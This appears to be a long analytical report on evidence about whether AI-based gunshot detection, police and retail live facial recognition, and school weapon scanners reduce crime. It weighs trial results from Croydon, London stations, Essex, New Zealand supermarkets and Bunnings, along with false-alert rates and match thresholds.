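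With the newer system in Kansas City, the odds that police would find no evidence of gunfire were 18% higher for reports from the covered area than for similar reports elsewhere. This difference is much smaller and could arise even without more false alerts if the sensors pick up more shots that leave no evidence.

The system also misses shootings, including 26 of the 52 serious ones in Durham. ShotSpotter is designed to detect only outdoor gunfire, but the evaluators attributed eight of the misses to human or system error. Neither kind of mistake shows up in the company's tests with live guns, in which engineers measure how accurately the system locates shots they know were fired.

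The burden of unfounded alerts falls on the neighbourhoods with sensors. In Kansas City, 68% of people in the covered area were not white, compared with 32% in the whole city, and the poverty rate was more than twice the city's. Cities generally put sensors where there is most gunfire, so these residents also stand to gain most if the system works. But officers responding to an alert expect to find someone with a gun, and anyone outside may become a suspect. Chicago's count of unfounded alerts does not measure how many people officers stopped, searched or frightened. To measure that harm, a city would have to record every stop that follows an alert, including those where officers find nothing.

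## Does police facial recognition deter crime?

Police announce live facial recognition with signs and stand near the cameras, so potential offenders are more likely to know about it than about a gunshot detector, whose microphones are too small to deter anyone. London's Metropolitan Police credit facial recognition with helping to cut crime, and police in Western Australia value it mainly as a deterrent. Neither force appears to have published a comparison with a similar place that had no facial recognition.

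### How a live deployment works

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure for a trial at London railway stations. The Metropolitan Police follow much the same steps.

| Step | What happens | What a passer-by could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | An officer approves the time and place, and police choose a watchlist | Any advance notice online |
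| Set-up | Police put up signs and position cameras and officers | Signs, cameras and officers |
| Scanning | Software converts each face into numbers and compares them with the watchlist | Nothing |
| Alert | If two faces are similar enough, a screen shows both images to police staff | Nothing |
| Check | Staff compare the images and decide whether to approach the person | Nothing |
| Stop | An officer speaks to the person, confirms who they are and may arrest them | The stop |

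The software flags two faces as a possible match if their similarity score passes a threshold, which British Transport Police set at 0.64. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) gives the results of individual deployments. On 29 December 2025, cameras in Manchester city centre scanned about 34,400 faces in just over four hours, using a watchlist of 8,684 people. They generated 11 alerts. Officers confirmed ten as correct and made three arrests. Earlier that month, cameras at a shopping precinct in Pendleton scanned 1,824 faces in four hours, using a shorter watchlist, and generated no alerts.

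### Who has reason to fear the cameras?

An ordinary camera can raise the risk of capture for anyone who offends in front of it. Live facial recognition adds a risk only for people on the watchlist, who face it just by being in the street. British Transport Police (2026) state that the system cannot identify anyone else. Walking past the cameras on the way to a shop therefore does not make a shoplifter who is not on the watchlist any more likely to be caught stealing.

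People who think they may be on the watchlist have a reason to avoid the area. This could prevent crimes there, but it could also move them to the next high street. Displacement matters less if police want to protect a particular event. The British Transport Police policy lists deterrence as one use of facial recognition and gives the example of a technology expo, where a watchlist could contain people who have threatened to attack attendees.

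Facial recognition could also deter theft by making a later arrest more likely. Suppose police catch 10% of thieves anyway and identify another 20% but can't find them. If cameras help police find half of that second group, the risk of arrest doubles to 20%. If they help find only one in 20, it rises to 11%. Either way, the cameras would deter only thieves who consider, before stealing, the chance of walking past one weeks later.

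The people most likely to be deterred are probably those who know that police already have their photograph, such as registered sex offenders and others living under court-imposed conditions. If any trip into town could lead to a check, they have a continuing reason to obey those conditions. Nobody has published figures on whether they comply more often where police use facial recognition.

### The Croydon pilot

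From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police used cameras on lampposts at the two ends of Croydon's high street. Staff monitored them remotely, and the force switched them on only when officers were present. Over 24 operations, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, police made 173 arrests, and there was one false alert. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime fell by 10.5%, with the largest reduction, 21%, in offences it classes as violence against women and girls.

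The cameras were on for only about 2.3% of the six months. The force reports one arrest every 35 minutes, so its 173 arrests imply about 101 hours of use (roughly four per operation) out of about 4,370. If crime was spread evenly over time, preventing every crime while the cameras were on would have cut the total by only 2.3%. If police had chosen hours with three times the usual amount of crime, the maximum would be about 7%. A more realistic 25% reduction during those busier hours, like the one at Stockholm's central subway stations, would cut the total by less than 2%.

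Because the cameras and the officers beside them were present for only a hundred hours, most of a 10.5% reduction would have to come from effects that lasted while the cameras were off and the officers were away.

The cameras could have a lasting deterrent effect. Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes them as a permanent installation, and someone passing a lamppost may not know whether its camera is active. The technology has also been widely publicized. Metropolitan Police Commissioner Mark Rowley says almost every British media outlet has covered the force's operations, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But the force says publicly that the cameras work only when officers are present, so a regular local thief could learn to look for the officers.

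The arrest figures give little sign that wanted people learned to stay away. Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* reports that the cameras led to one arrest every 34 minutes in the first three months. Together with the final results, this implies about one every 36 minutes in the second half of the pilot. Three-quarters of the people arrested in the first half lived in Croydon, so they had a fair chance of hearing about the cameras. If many wanted people had started avoiding the high street, arrests should have become noticeably rarer. However, police drew up a new watchlist for each operation, so newly wanted people may have replaced those who stayed away.

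### Other explanations for the fall in crime

The arrests might account for much of the fall without any deterrence. Suppose a third of the 173 people went into custody and would otherwise each have committed two recorded offences a month in the area. On average, about three months of the pilot remained after each arrest, so custody would have prevented around 350 offences. That would account for the entire 10.5% fall from the earlier period's 3,300 offences. At one offence every two months, custody would explain about a quarter of the fall. The Metropolitan Police have not published the figures needed to choose between these assumptions.

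Arrests could also explain why violence against women and girls fell most. Much of this violence happens at home, out of view of high-street cameras, but a third of the arrests in the first three months were for such offences.

The earlier year is also a poor baseline because police were already using facial recognition in Croydon. Deployments there led to 249 arrests between the start of 2024 and the middle of the pilot, roughly 145 of them before the pilot began. The 10.5% figure therefore probably compares cameras on lampposts with occasional cameras on vans. If the vans had already reduced crime, the figure would understate the total effect of facial recognition. But it does not measure the effect of introducing the technology to a town for the first time.

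Regression to the mean may have contributed, and crime may have been falling anyway. London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per head on record. Rowley partly credits facial recognition, but a citywide decline also suggests that crime in Croydon might have fallen without the pilot. Murders are too small a share of crime to settle this. A useful comparison would cover all recorded crime in similar London town centres, but the force has not provided one. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) points out that the force also gave no evidence directly linking the fall in violence against women and girls to facial recognition.

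Sussex is a rough comparison. According to Biometric Update, the county's police and crime commissioner said that offences had fallen by nearly 10% in areas where police had used facial recognition. Sussex police had deployed it only eight times by then, a third as many as in Croydon, and the deployments were part of a national campaign that also increased patrols. Offences fell by similar amounts in both places despite the difference in deployments, which is easier to explain by the patrols or a general decline in crime than by facial recognition, although the two forces may have measured the change differently.

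The Metropolitan Police promised an evaluation of the pilot but had not released a full one when Statewatch requested it under freedom of information law (*England*, 2026). The force replied that its annual report on facial recognition, due around October 2026, would include information on the pilot. That report does not appear to have come out by early December. It would need monthly crime counts for Croydon and similar places, and the hours officers patrolled in each, to separate the possible explanations.

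Rowley cited Croydon's fall in crime to justify expanding the pilot, with similar cameras planned for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). Police will be able to move these cameras as hotspots change, and they plan to extend the scheme across London from 2027. The first sites include Oxford Street, where the cameras are due to start in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

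Oxford Street will be a poor place for a before-and-after comparison. The city has just pedestrianised it, which changes the crowds and escape routes regardless of the cameras.

### The trials in railway stations and Western Australia

British Transport Police began their facial recognition trial in February 2026. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that they scanned more than 500,000 faces over six months, at a cost of about £320,000. The only alert was false, and the cameras led to no arrests.

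| | Croydon | London stations | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 470,000+ | 500,000+ | 900,000+ |
| Arrests after alerts | 173 | 0 | 79 |
| Faces per arrest | About 2,700 | – | More than 11,000 |
| Reported change in crime | −10.5% | A fall of unstated size | No figure |

The lack of matches probably had several causes. British Transport Police told Jaffer (2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*) that they had set a high threshold to avoid misidentifying people. According to their policy, the system may also miss more matches in crowds. The watchlist contained only people who were of interest to the force for serious offences and of whom it had its own custody photograph. In Croydon, by contrast, police were looking mostly for local people on a local high street.

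A short watchlist alone would probably not explain the result. At the rate of the December deployment in Manchester, even a list of 500 people would have generated about nine alerts among 500,000 faces. The people on the railway list may have passed through those stations less often than wanted people pass through central Manchester.

Wanted people may also have avoided the cameras. The force published details of each deployment beforehand, marked the scanning zones and left other routes open. In that case, the absence of arrests could be a sign of success. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) quotes an interview in which Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, distinguished between keeping people away and catching them: "Success in a shop means no such people coming in." For police trying to catch people, he added, success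 means catching them. The railway trial failed by that second standard, because the force had set out to find people wanted for serious offences.

An absence of arrests doesn't show deterrence without evidence that people on the watchlist would otherwise have been there. The arrests in Croydon suggest that signs announcing the cameras don't keep all wanted people away, so avoidance is unlikely to fully explain an absence of arrests.

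Crime also fell during the railway deployments. British Transport Police gave no figure, but attributed the fall to "the broader policing activity and increased officer presence". Its cameras caught nobody, but officers made at least 13 arrests during the deployments without them, for offences such as theft and breaching court orders. The other force also used visible officers alongside facial recognition, but presented its fall in crime as evidence for the technology.

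The railway force's interpretation is more cautious but also untested. Its signs and cameras could have deterred some people even if the system produced no matches. The policy allows facial recognition only alongside existing operations, so the trial could not separate the effect of the cameras from that of the officers.

Priks estimated that ordinary cameras in Stockholm's subway cost about $2,000 per crime prevented. To match this, ignoring inflation, the railway trial's spending would have had to prevent roughly 200 crimes over 18 deployments, or about a dozen each time. That seems a lot for deployments lasting a few hours, though part of the money paid for officers who also did other work. British Transport Police has nevertheless extended the trial to November and into Underground stations, according to its *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

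In Western Australia, Police Commissioner Col Blanch has called deterrence the primary goal, but he told 6PR that his measure of success was "policing visibility" and "bringing our community along with us". A force could achieve both without preventing any crime. 6PR's report includes no crime figures.

### A study of 268 American cities

The broadest evidence on facial recognition and crime comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), which covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Police departments adopted the technology in different years, so the researchers could use a version of difference-in-differences. In simplified form, it estimates b in

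crime = city effect + year effect + b × F + other factors

where F is 1 if the city's police have facial recognition that year and 0 if they don't. The city effect removes lasting differences, such as one city always being more violent than another. The year effect removes changes that affect every city equally, such as a national fall in murder. A negative b means that crime fell more, or rose less, in cities after they adopted the technology.

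The researchers found lower rates of serious violence and homicide after adoption, and no sign that facial recognition led to over-policing or widened racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. This does not rule out disparities in stops or in arrests for lesser offences. Their tests supported the assumption of parallel trends, which makes the study much stronger evidence than the before-and-after figure from Croydon.

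Even so, as with Flock's cameras, other police work may have changed at the same time. A department that buys facial recognition may also hire detectives, install cameras or open a real-time crime centre.

Reductions were larger in cities that adopted the technology earlier, and the researchers suggest that its benefits grow with time. Police may need years to learn to use it well. But early adopters started with much less accurate software, so some of their advantage may come from other differences between them and later adopters.

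If facial recognition did reduce violence in these cities, it probably did not do so through visible deterrence. American police have mostly used it to identify suspects after a crime, so there is no van or sign for a potential offender to see. The searches could reduce violence by helping detectives arrest people who would otherwise have attacked someone else, or stop a cycle of retaliation. They could also deter people who hear that police are solving more cases. Either effect would support using facial recognition in investigations, but would not show that scanning crowds in a shopping street deters people.

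### Arrests as a benefit in their own right

Police can make a case for live facial recognition from arrests alone, because an arrest matters to victims even if it has no measurable effect on the crime rate. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls. In Croydon, police arrested a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years and a man wanted for rape. Wilding and Boffey, in *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*, describe a registered sex offender who was jailed for two years after a camera identified him while he was alone with a six-year-old girl.

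Police also argue that the technology saves time. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police and nationally, points to growing demand and fewer officers. If ten officers had worked at each Croydon operation, the 173 arrests would have taken about six officer-hours each, not counting time spent preparing watchlists and processing arrests. The force says facial recognition is much faster than methods such as door-to-door enquiries. That seems plausible for people police have already failed to find at home.

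Counting arrests alone overstates this benefit, because police would eventually have found some of these people anyway and the cameras only led to their arrest sooner. Arresting someone a week earlier does little good if they missed a court date, but it may do a great deal if they are likely to attack a partner. Arrests also vary in seriousness. In Croydon, 37 were for breaching court-imposed conditions, and such breaches can be dangerous or minor.

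Most of the arrests seem to have had some legal basis beyond the alert. Of the 249 arrests in Croydon from the start of 2024 to the middle of the pilot, 193 had led to a charge or caution. Inside Croydon notes that the force has given no conviction figures for the more than 3,000 arrests it reports across London over two years. Even conviction figures would not show how much facial recognition adds. To measure that, police could put a random half of a list of wanted people on the watchlists and look for the rest by ordinary means, then compare how soon they found each group and how many further offences each committed. For ethical reasons, they might have to leave out the most dangerous suspects and use every available method to find them.

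## What have AI systems in shops and schools achieved?

A shop can use facial recognition in ways that police on a high street cannot. Everyone enters through its doors, staff can turn people away, and the watchlist can consist of people who have already stolen or threatened someone there. Many of them return. Repeat offenders were responsible for almost 38% of incidents at one New Zealand supermarket group in mid-2024, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware chain, told a tribunal that a tenth of offenders caused at least 66% of its theft losses, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026).

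These figures also limit what the technology can do. Even if the supermarkets kept out every repeat offender, 62% of incidents would remain.

A match in a shop usually leads to a conversation rather than an arrest. Staff may call the police or ask the person to leave. This can stop an offence the person was about to commit, which is useful but neither deterrence nor an apprehension effect. It can also provoke the kind of confrontation the shop wanted to avoid.

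### The Foodstuffs trial

The most informative public test ran from 8 February to 7 September 2024 in 25 supermarkets of Foodstuffs North Island, the cooperative behind Pak'nSave and New World. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner had recommended a trial to find out whether facial recognition reduced serious crime better than less intrusive measures, according to his office's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*.

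According to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026), stores' watchlists could include only people aged 18 or over who had behaved in a seriously harmful way. Stores did not share watchlists with each other, and two trained staff had to check every alert.

Foodstuffs paid an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to evaluate its use of facial recognition. Scarlatti estimated that the technology had reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 events. This category included assaults, abuse and other aggressive or disorderly conduct. Scarlatti credited roughly half of the reduction to staff who approached known offenders and the rest to deterrence.

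Foodstuffs published no margin of error with these figures, but we can estimate a rough one. If 100 fewer events is a 16% reduction, the stores had about 525 events instead of the 625 expected without the cameras. We assume that a similar group of stores without cameras had about 625 events both before and during the trial. With the usual allowance for fluctuating crime counts, the 95% confidence interval for the cameras' effect would run from a fall of about a third to a small rise. Scarlatti may have had more data or a more precise method, but an estimate from a trial of this size could easily be ten percentage points off.

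The comparison with other stores also had problems, according to passages of the Commissioner's full report cited in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post by Sagen for a civil liberties group. Stores without the cameras lost enthusiasm for the trial and supplied poorer data as it went on, and the evaluation's method changed after the trial had begun. Sagen concludes that the trial failed to show that the technology was necessary.

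The poor data may, however, have made facial recognition look less effective than it was. If the comparison stores stopped recording some of their incidents, harm there would appear to fall. The choice of stores could have had the opposite effect. Foodstuffs did not assign the cameras at random, and if it favoured stores that had just had an unusually bad period, some of the improvement would be regression to the mean.

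The company's general crime figures don't show whether facial recognition reduced crime, because they include stores without it. In September 2024 the company announced that incidents across all its stores had fallen by 8% in a quarter, but by December it was reporting a 41% rise in a year. When the trial ended, the company's general counsel could not say how crime had changed in the 25 trial stores, according to RNZ (2024). Scoop's *Foodstuffs North Island’s Facial Recognition Trial Ends With Early Results Showing Success* gave the company's first estimate of the benefit, 130 incidents avoided, which was about 30 higher than the final estimate.

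### How much of it was deterrence?

Scarlatti's director attributed "the remainder" of the reduction, after accounting for staff approaches, to deterrence. That remainder is about 50 events, or two per store over the whole trial. It also includes the effect of any other cause the evaluation missed, such as more alert staff, an extra guard or chance.

Some deterrence is still plausible, because people whom staff have recognised and turned away have good reason to expect it to happen again. The cameras probably deterred everyone else less, since only 67% of customers surveyed knew that their store used facial recognition, according to the inquiry report that Sagen quotes.

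The people who stayed away may have gone elsewhere. Since stores did not share watchlists, an offender could walk into the next supermarket at no added risk. If that supermarket was a comparison store, the estimated reduction would be too large.

The age limit protects children, but it also exempts many of the worst offenders, who have no reason to fear the cameras if they know about it. Foodstuffs South Island, a separate cooperative, later began its own trial with the same age limit. Six in ten of the top offenders across its stores are under 18, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*.

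### Alerts and mistakes

| Foodstuffs North Island trial | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Confirmed matches | 1,208 |
| People approached after an alert | About 870 |
| Wrong person approached, according to Scarlatti | 9 |
| Of these, asked to leave | 2 |

Each store averaged about 42,000 scans per day, many of them repeat scans of the same shoppers, so any error rate per scan looks tiny. The share of approaches that went wrong is a more useful measure, and it was about 1% on Scarlatti's figures.

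Foodstuffs says it got alerts right "over 98% of the time", but 69% of alerts were confirmed matches, so the 98% figure must measure something else. The other 534 alerts probably include both wrong matches and cases where the person left before anyone could check.

Poor records make the number of mistakes uncertain. The inquiry estimated that in up to 13 cases staff approached someone without the required double check or later found they had the wrong person. In 31 further cases staff approached someone but did not note whether the match was correct, and in 73 others the notes were unclear. Sagen adds these up to 117 potential failures, a fair count of possible mistakes but not an estimate of how many people stores wrongly accused. If those 13 cases and all 31 undocumented approaches were mistakes, about 5% of approaches would have gone wrong.

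Scarlatti blamed all nine of its cases on human error, but the technology created the opportunities for those errors. Sagen quotes a passage from the inquiry report in which the evaluator judged that facial recognition most likely increases the chance of a false approach because staff approach more people.

Nobody can say whether the mistakes fell more heavily on some groups. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* reports that Foodstuffs had collected no evidence on whether its use of the technology was racially discriminatory. The missing evidence matters because the developers trained the software overseas, without data on New Zealand's population.

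### The Commissioner's verdict and what followed

In June 2025 the Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high because the cameras scanned every visitor, but found that the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) also calls the technology effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violence, but recommends treating the results with "a degree of caution". This is mainly because of racial bias, though the weak comparison between stores is at least as good a reason for caution.

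Foodstuffs took the findings as confirmation that the trial had succeeded, and other retailers have followed. Bunnings had facial recognition in all its New Zealand stores by July 2026, and Woolworths was testing it in two Auckland supermarkets in December after a reported 360% rise in weapons incidents over four years. A privacy code for biometric data now requires such companies to show that the technology is necessary and proportionate and that they have considered less intrusive options.

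The Woolworths trial is unlikely to show whether the cameras work. Based on the Foodstuffs figures, a store has about 25 serious events in seven months, so two such stores would have about 50. A 16% reduction would mean eight fewer events, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

Bunnings (2026) reports that 69% of staff in its New Zealand stores say facial recognition has improved safety. Staff who feel safer are better off even if nothing else has changed, but their opinion is a poor measure of crime. The number of threatening incidents is a better measure. Bunnings counted 697 in those stores, up from 303 four years earlier, and could publish the same count for the period after it switched on the cameras.

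### Bunnings in Australia

Bunnings first used facial recognition in about 60 Australian stores from November 2018 to November 2021, with a watchlist of a few hundred people. In 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled this unlawful. Customers had not consented, many did not know they were being scanned, and the intrusion was out of proportion to the problem, as Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* explains.

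In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the central part of that decision. It ruled that Bunnings could scan faces without consent to deal with violence and theft by repeat offenders. But it upheld the findings that the company had failed to inform customers properly and should have carried out a formal privacy assessment.

The tribunal only had to decide whether Bunnings had reasonable grounds for believing that facial recognition was necessary, not whether it objectively was, according to *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, an analysis by the law firm KWM. One of those grounds was that the system had generated a significant number of matches and alerts. This shows that it could recognise known offenders, but also that they kept coming. The tribunal also considered evidence of a significant reduction in theft, according to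 Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*. Such evidence may be enough to make a belief reasonable, but that is a much lower standard than a comparison with similar stores.

Bunnings had not set up the system to deter people. Its early signs mentioned only video surveillance, and later ones said the surveillance "may include facial recognition". The company argued that saying more in its privacy policy would have tipped off offenders. The tribunal replied that notice can itself deter offenders.

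The Commissioner did not appeal the ruling, but called it "a useful case study, rather than a green light" in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*. In December 2026 Bunnings announced plans to bring facial recognition to most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027 and expanding to Victoria from mid-2027, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026).

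This staggered schedule means Bunnings could compare the change in threatening, aggressive or violent events in South Australian stores with the change in Victorian stores still waiting for cameras. Researchers evaluated the cameras in Stockholm's subway in much the same way. Bunnings counts these events, and recorded 8,066 in its Australian stores in 2025–26. But it would have to separately analyse the 70 sites where it is also installing entry and exit gates this financial year.

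### If a shop lists the wrong person

A shopper can be wrongly flagged because the software mistakes them for somebody on the watchlist or because the shop put them on it unfairly. Staff can catch a mistaken match by comparing two photographs, but this check won't reveal an unfair listing, because both photographs show the same person. Unfair listing is a realistic possibility, since Bunnings listed some people on suspicion alone.

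A New Zealand shopper can complain to the store and then to the Privacy Commissioner. Wright reports in *Fighting violence with facial recognition* (2024) that a woman in Rotorua took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal after staff at a New World supermarket misidentified and removed her. Clearing one's name this way takes a lot of effort, and some people would shop elsewhere instead if their town had another supermarket.

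People wrongly put on a shop's watchlist must also find out about it before they can challenge the listing. Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology* notes concerns that retailers could put customers on watchlists without transparency or redress. A shop could fix much of this by telling people when it lists them, giving the reason and an expiry date, and letting someone outside the store hear appeals. Telling people they are listed would also improve deterrence.

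### Weapon scanners in schools

Schools control their entrances too, and the same pupils come through them every morning. But a weapon scanner detects objects rather than identifying people, so it needs no watchlist and can detect a weapon carried by a pupil who has never been in trouble. Evolv, an American company, makes the best-known AI scanners. Pupils walk between two pillars with their bags on while sensors measure how the objects they carry disturb an electromagnetic field. Software is meant to distinguish weapons from harmless items, and staff search anyone the scanner flags.

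In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of overstating how well its scanners work. According to the FTC's complaint, the company claimed that they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, but they missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops and water bottles. In October 2022 a pupil got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another pupil with it. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the FTC put the resulting false alarm rate at 50%.

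Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The case was about advertising, so it did not determine whether the scanners deter anyone.

A 50% false alarm rate would remove much of the benefit of a walk-through scanner. In a school with 1,000 pupils, staff would have to search about 500 bags every morning, which would take five people 50 minutes at 30 seconds per bag. The rate depends heavily on the scanner's sensitivity setting and where it is used. When New York police tested Evolv scanners in the subway in 2024, they reported 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or 4.3%, along with 12 knives and no guns. At that rate, the same five staff would finish in about four minutes, but a less sensitive setting may let more knives through.

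### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Video gun detection software scans images from a school's existing cameras for the shape of a gun and sends any likely match to a person to check. It cannot detect a gun inside a bag, so a pupil who keeps a weapon hidden has little reason to fear it.

On 20 October 2025 such a system, made by Omnilert, flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating crisps after football practice and had put the empty packet in his pocket. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

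The school district's safety staff had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert acknowledged a false positive but maintained that its system had functioned as intended. As in the New Zealand supermarkets, requiring people to check each alert gave no protection when staff failed to follow or communicate the result.

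The same company's software also missed a real gun at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a pupil shot another pupil dead and then killed himself. The school district said the cameras did not have a clear enough view of the weapon.

### Do scanners keep weapons out of school?

No controlled study appears to have tested whether AI scanners or video gun detection deter pupils from bringing weapons to school. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary metal detectors. Hankin, Hertz and Simon (2011) reviewed 15 years of research in *Impacts of Metal Detector Use in Schools* and found only seven relevant studies, which they judged insufficient to show whether detectors reduce violence. In a survey of New York pupils, about 8% at schools with detectors said they had carried a weapon inside the building, compared with about 14% at other schools. But the two groups were equally likely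 to report carrying a weapon anywhere, in or out of school, and the schools may have differed in other ways.

If the difference was real, detectors kept some weapons out of the building but did not lead pupils to stop carrying them. A pupil who carries a knife for protection on the way home may hide it near the gate or hand it to a friend through a side door. Keeping weapons out of the building could still prevent stabbings in corridors.

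A school's scanner may find fewer weapons because pupils have stopped bringing them, because pupils have found another way in, or because the scanner misses more of them. The number of weapons found therefore can't settle whether the scanner deters pupils from bringing them. Anonymous surveys in schools that get scanners at different times would be more informative.

School shootings are too rare for even a good survey to help. Suppose one school in 2,000 has a shooting in a given year. A district with 100 schools would then have a 78% chance of going five years without one even if it bought nothing, so having no shootings after installing scanners is almost no evidence that they work.

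A higher risk of arrest is also unlikely to deter a pupil who expects to die in the attack. A scanner might still detect the gun at the door, but someone would then have to stop an armed person there, possibly next to a queue of other pupils.

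## How often are uninvolved people wrongly flagged?

A weapon scanner set to high sensitivity can flag half the pupils in a school. Police facial recognition wrongly flags far fewer people, often fewer than one for every 200,000 faces it scans. A large share of its alerts can still be wrong, because almost nobody who walks past the cameras is on the watchlist.

### The match threshold

A higher match threshold reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people, because two images of the same person sometimes score lower than images of two different people. For example, a wanted man in a sunhat may score lower than an innocent man who looks like him. Each company's software has its own scale, so British Transport Police's threshold of 0.64 can't be used to choose the right setting for another company's software.

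The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured this trade-off for the software that Essex Police use. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used footage from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which 401 recruits, mostly actors and extras, each walked past the cameras about ten times among the crowd. It measured detection by putting the recruits on a watchlist alongside about 180,000 custody photographs. It measured false alerts by taking the recruits off the list and counting how often the software matched them to somebody still on it.

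The table gives the results scaled to a watchlist of 18,000. The last column adds an example in which 10,000 people pass the cameras and five of them are on the watchlist.

| Threshold | Wanted people detected | False positive rate | Precision in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 28% |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 47% |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 72% |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 90% |

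Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 makes the system miss seven more of every hundred wanted people but cuts false alerts by a factor of about 24.

Essex Police use a facial recognition threshold of 55. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises the force's deployments, reports a test of a lower threshold. At Southend in October 2024, the cameras scanned 39,401 faces and raised five alerts, one of them false. When the force reran the footage at a threshold of 40, the software flagged nine people. The four extra people looked like people on the watchlist, but the force could not be sure they were matches.

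### Why a tiny error rate can produce many wrong alerts

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how many wanted people walk past:

precision = (w × d) / (w × d + (n − w) × f)

At a threshold of 55, the system detects 89% of passers-by who are on the watchlist and wrongly flags 0.017% of those who are not. If five of 10,000 passers-by are on the watchlist, it raises about 4.5 correct alerts and 1.7 false ones on average, so about 72% of its alerts are correct. If only one is on the watchlist, it raises about 0.9 correct alerts and still 1.7 false ones, and the share of correct alerts falls to about 34%. If nobody on the watchlist walks past, every alert is false.

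Police can reduce false alerts by using a shorter watchlist, because each passer-by is then less likely to resemble someone on it. The laboratory expects one false alert per 57,000 people when the watchlist has 1,800 faces instead of 18,000. At that rate, precision in the two examples rises to about 96% and 84%.

List length also matters when police choose a threshold. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, said that lowering the threshold to 51 would find 1.7% more wanted people but might not be worth a 0.23% rise in false alerts. The 0.23% figure appears to come from the 180,000-face watchlist. For Essex's usual list of about 2,000, it would be roughly 0.003%, or one extra false alert per 39,000 faces. But Essex has averaged about five alerts per 34,000 faces, so on the laboratory's figures the lower threshold would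 still cause around ten extra false alerts for each extra wanted person found.

The laboratory's false positive rate is uncertain because, at a threshold of 55, it is based on seven false alerts from three people. The averages for each group imply that five of the seven came from one woman, whom the software flagged on about half of her walks.

This also shows that some people are more likely than others to trigger false alerts. Most people may never trigger one, while someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist could do so on every other trip to the shops.

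### What police forces report

The table compares the Croydon pilot and the railway trial that Liang described with other deployments. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces across London in 2025. The Essex figures come from Jennings and, for 2026, from a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Hertfordshire Constabulary publishes results for four deployments.

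| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot | 470,000+ | At least 174 | 1 | 1 in 470,000 |
| London, 2025 | 3 million+ | – | 12 | 1 in 250,000 |
| London stations | 500,000+ | 1 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Essex, 2024–25 | 2.59 million | About 350 | 4 | 1 in 650,000 |
| Essex, from April 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | – |
| Hertfordshire | 140,000 | 1 | Not stated | – |

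The error rate per face is a passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged on each walk past the cameras, while officers need the error rate per alert to judge how far to trust an alert. In the railway trial, the software made one mistake in 500,000 faces, and all of its alerts were wrong. In Essex, the error rate was one in 650,000 faces and about one in 90 alerts.

Police usually quote false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, while critics usually quote them as a share of all alerts. Tony Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that researchers found only eight of 42 matches were correct in six early London trials. If those cameras had scanned 34,000 faces, the 34 errors would have been 0.1% of faces scanned. The technology has since improved by both measures. In Croydon, fewer than 1% of alerts were false.

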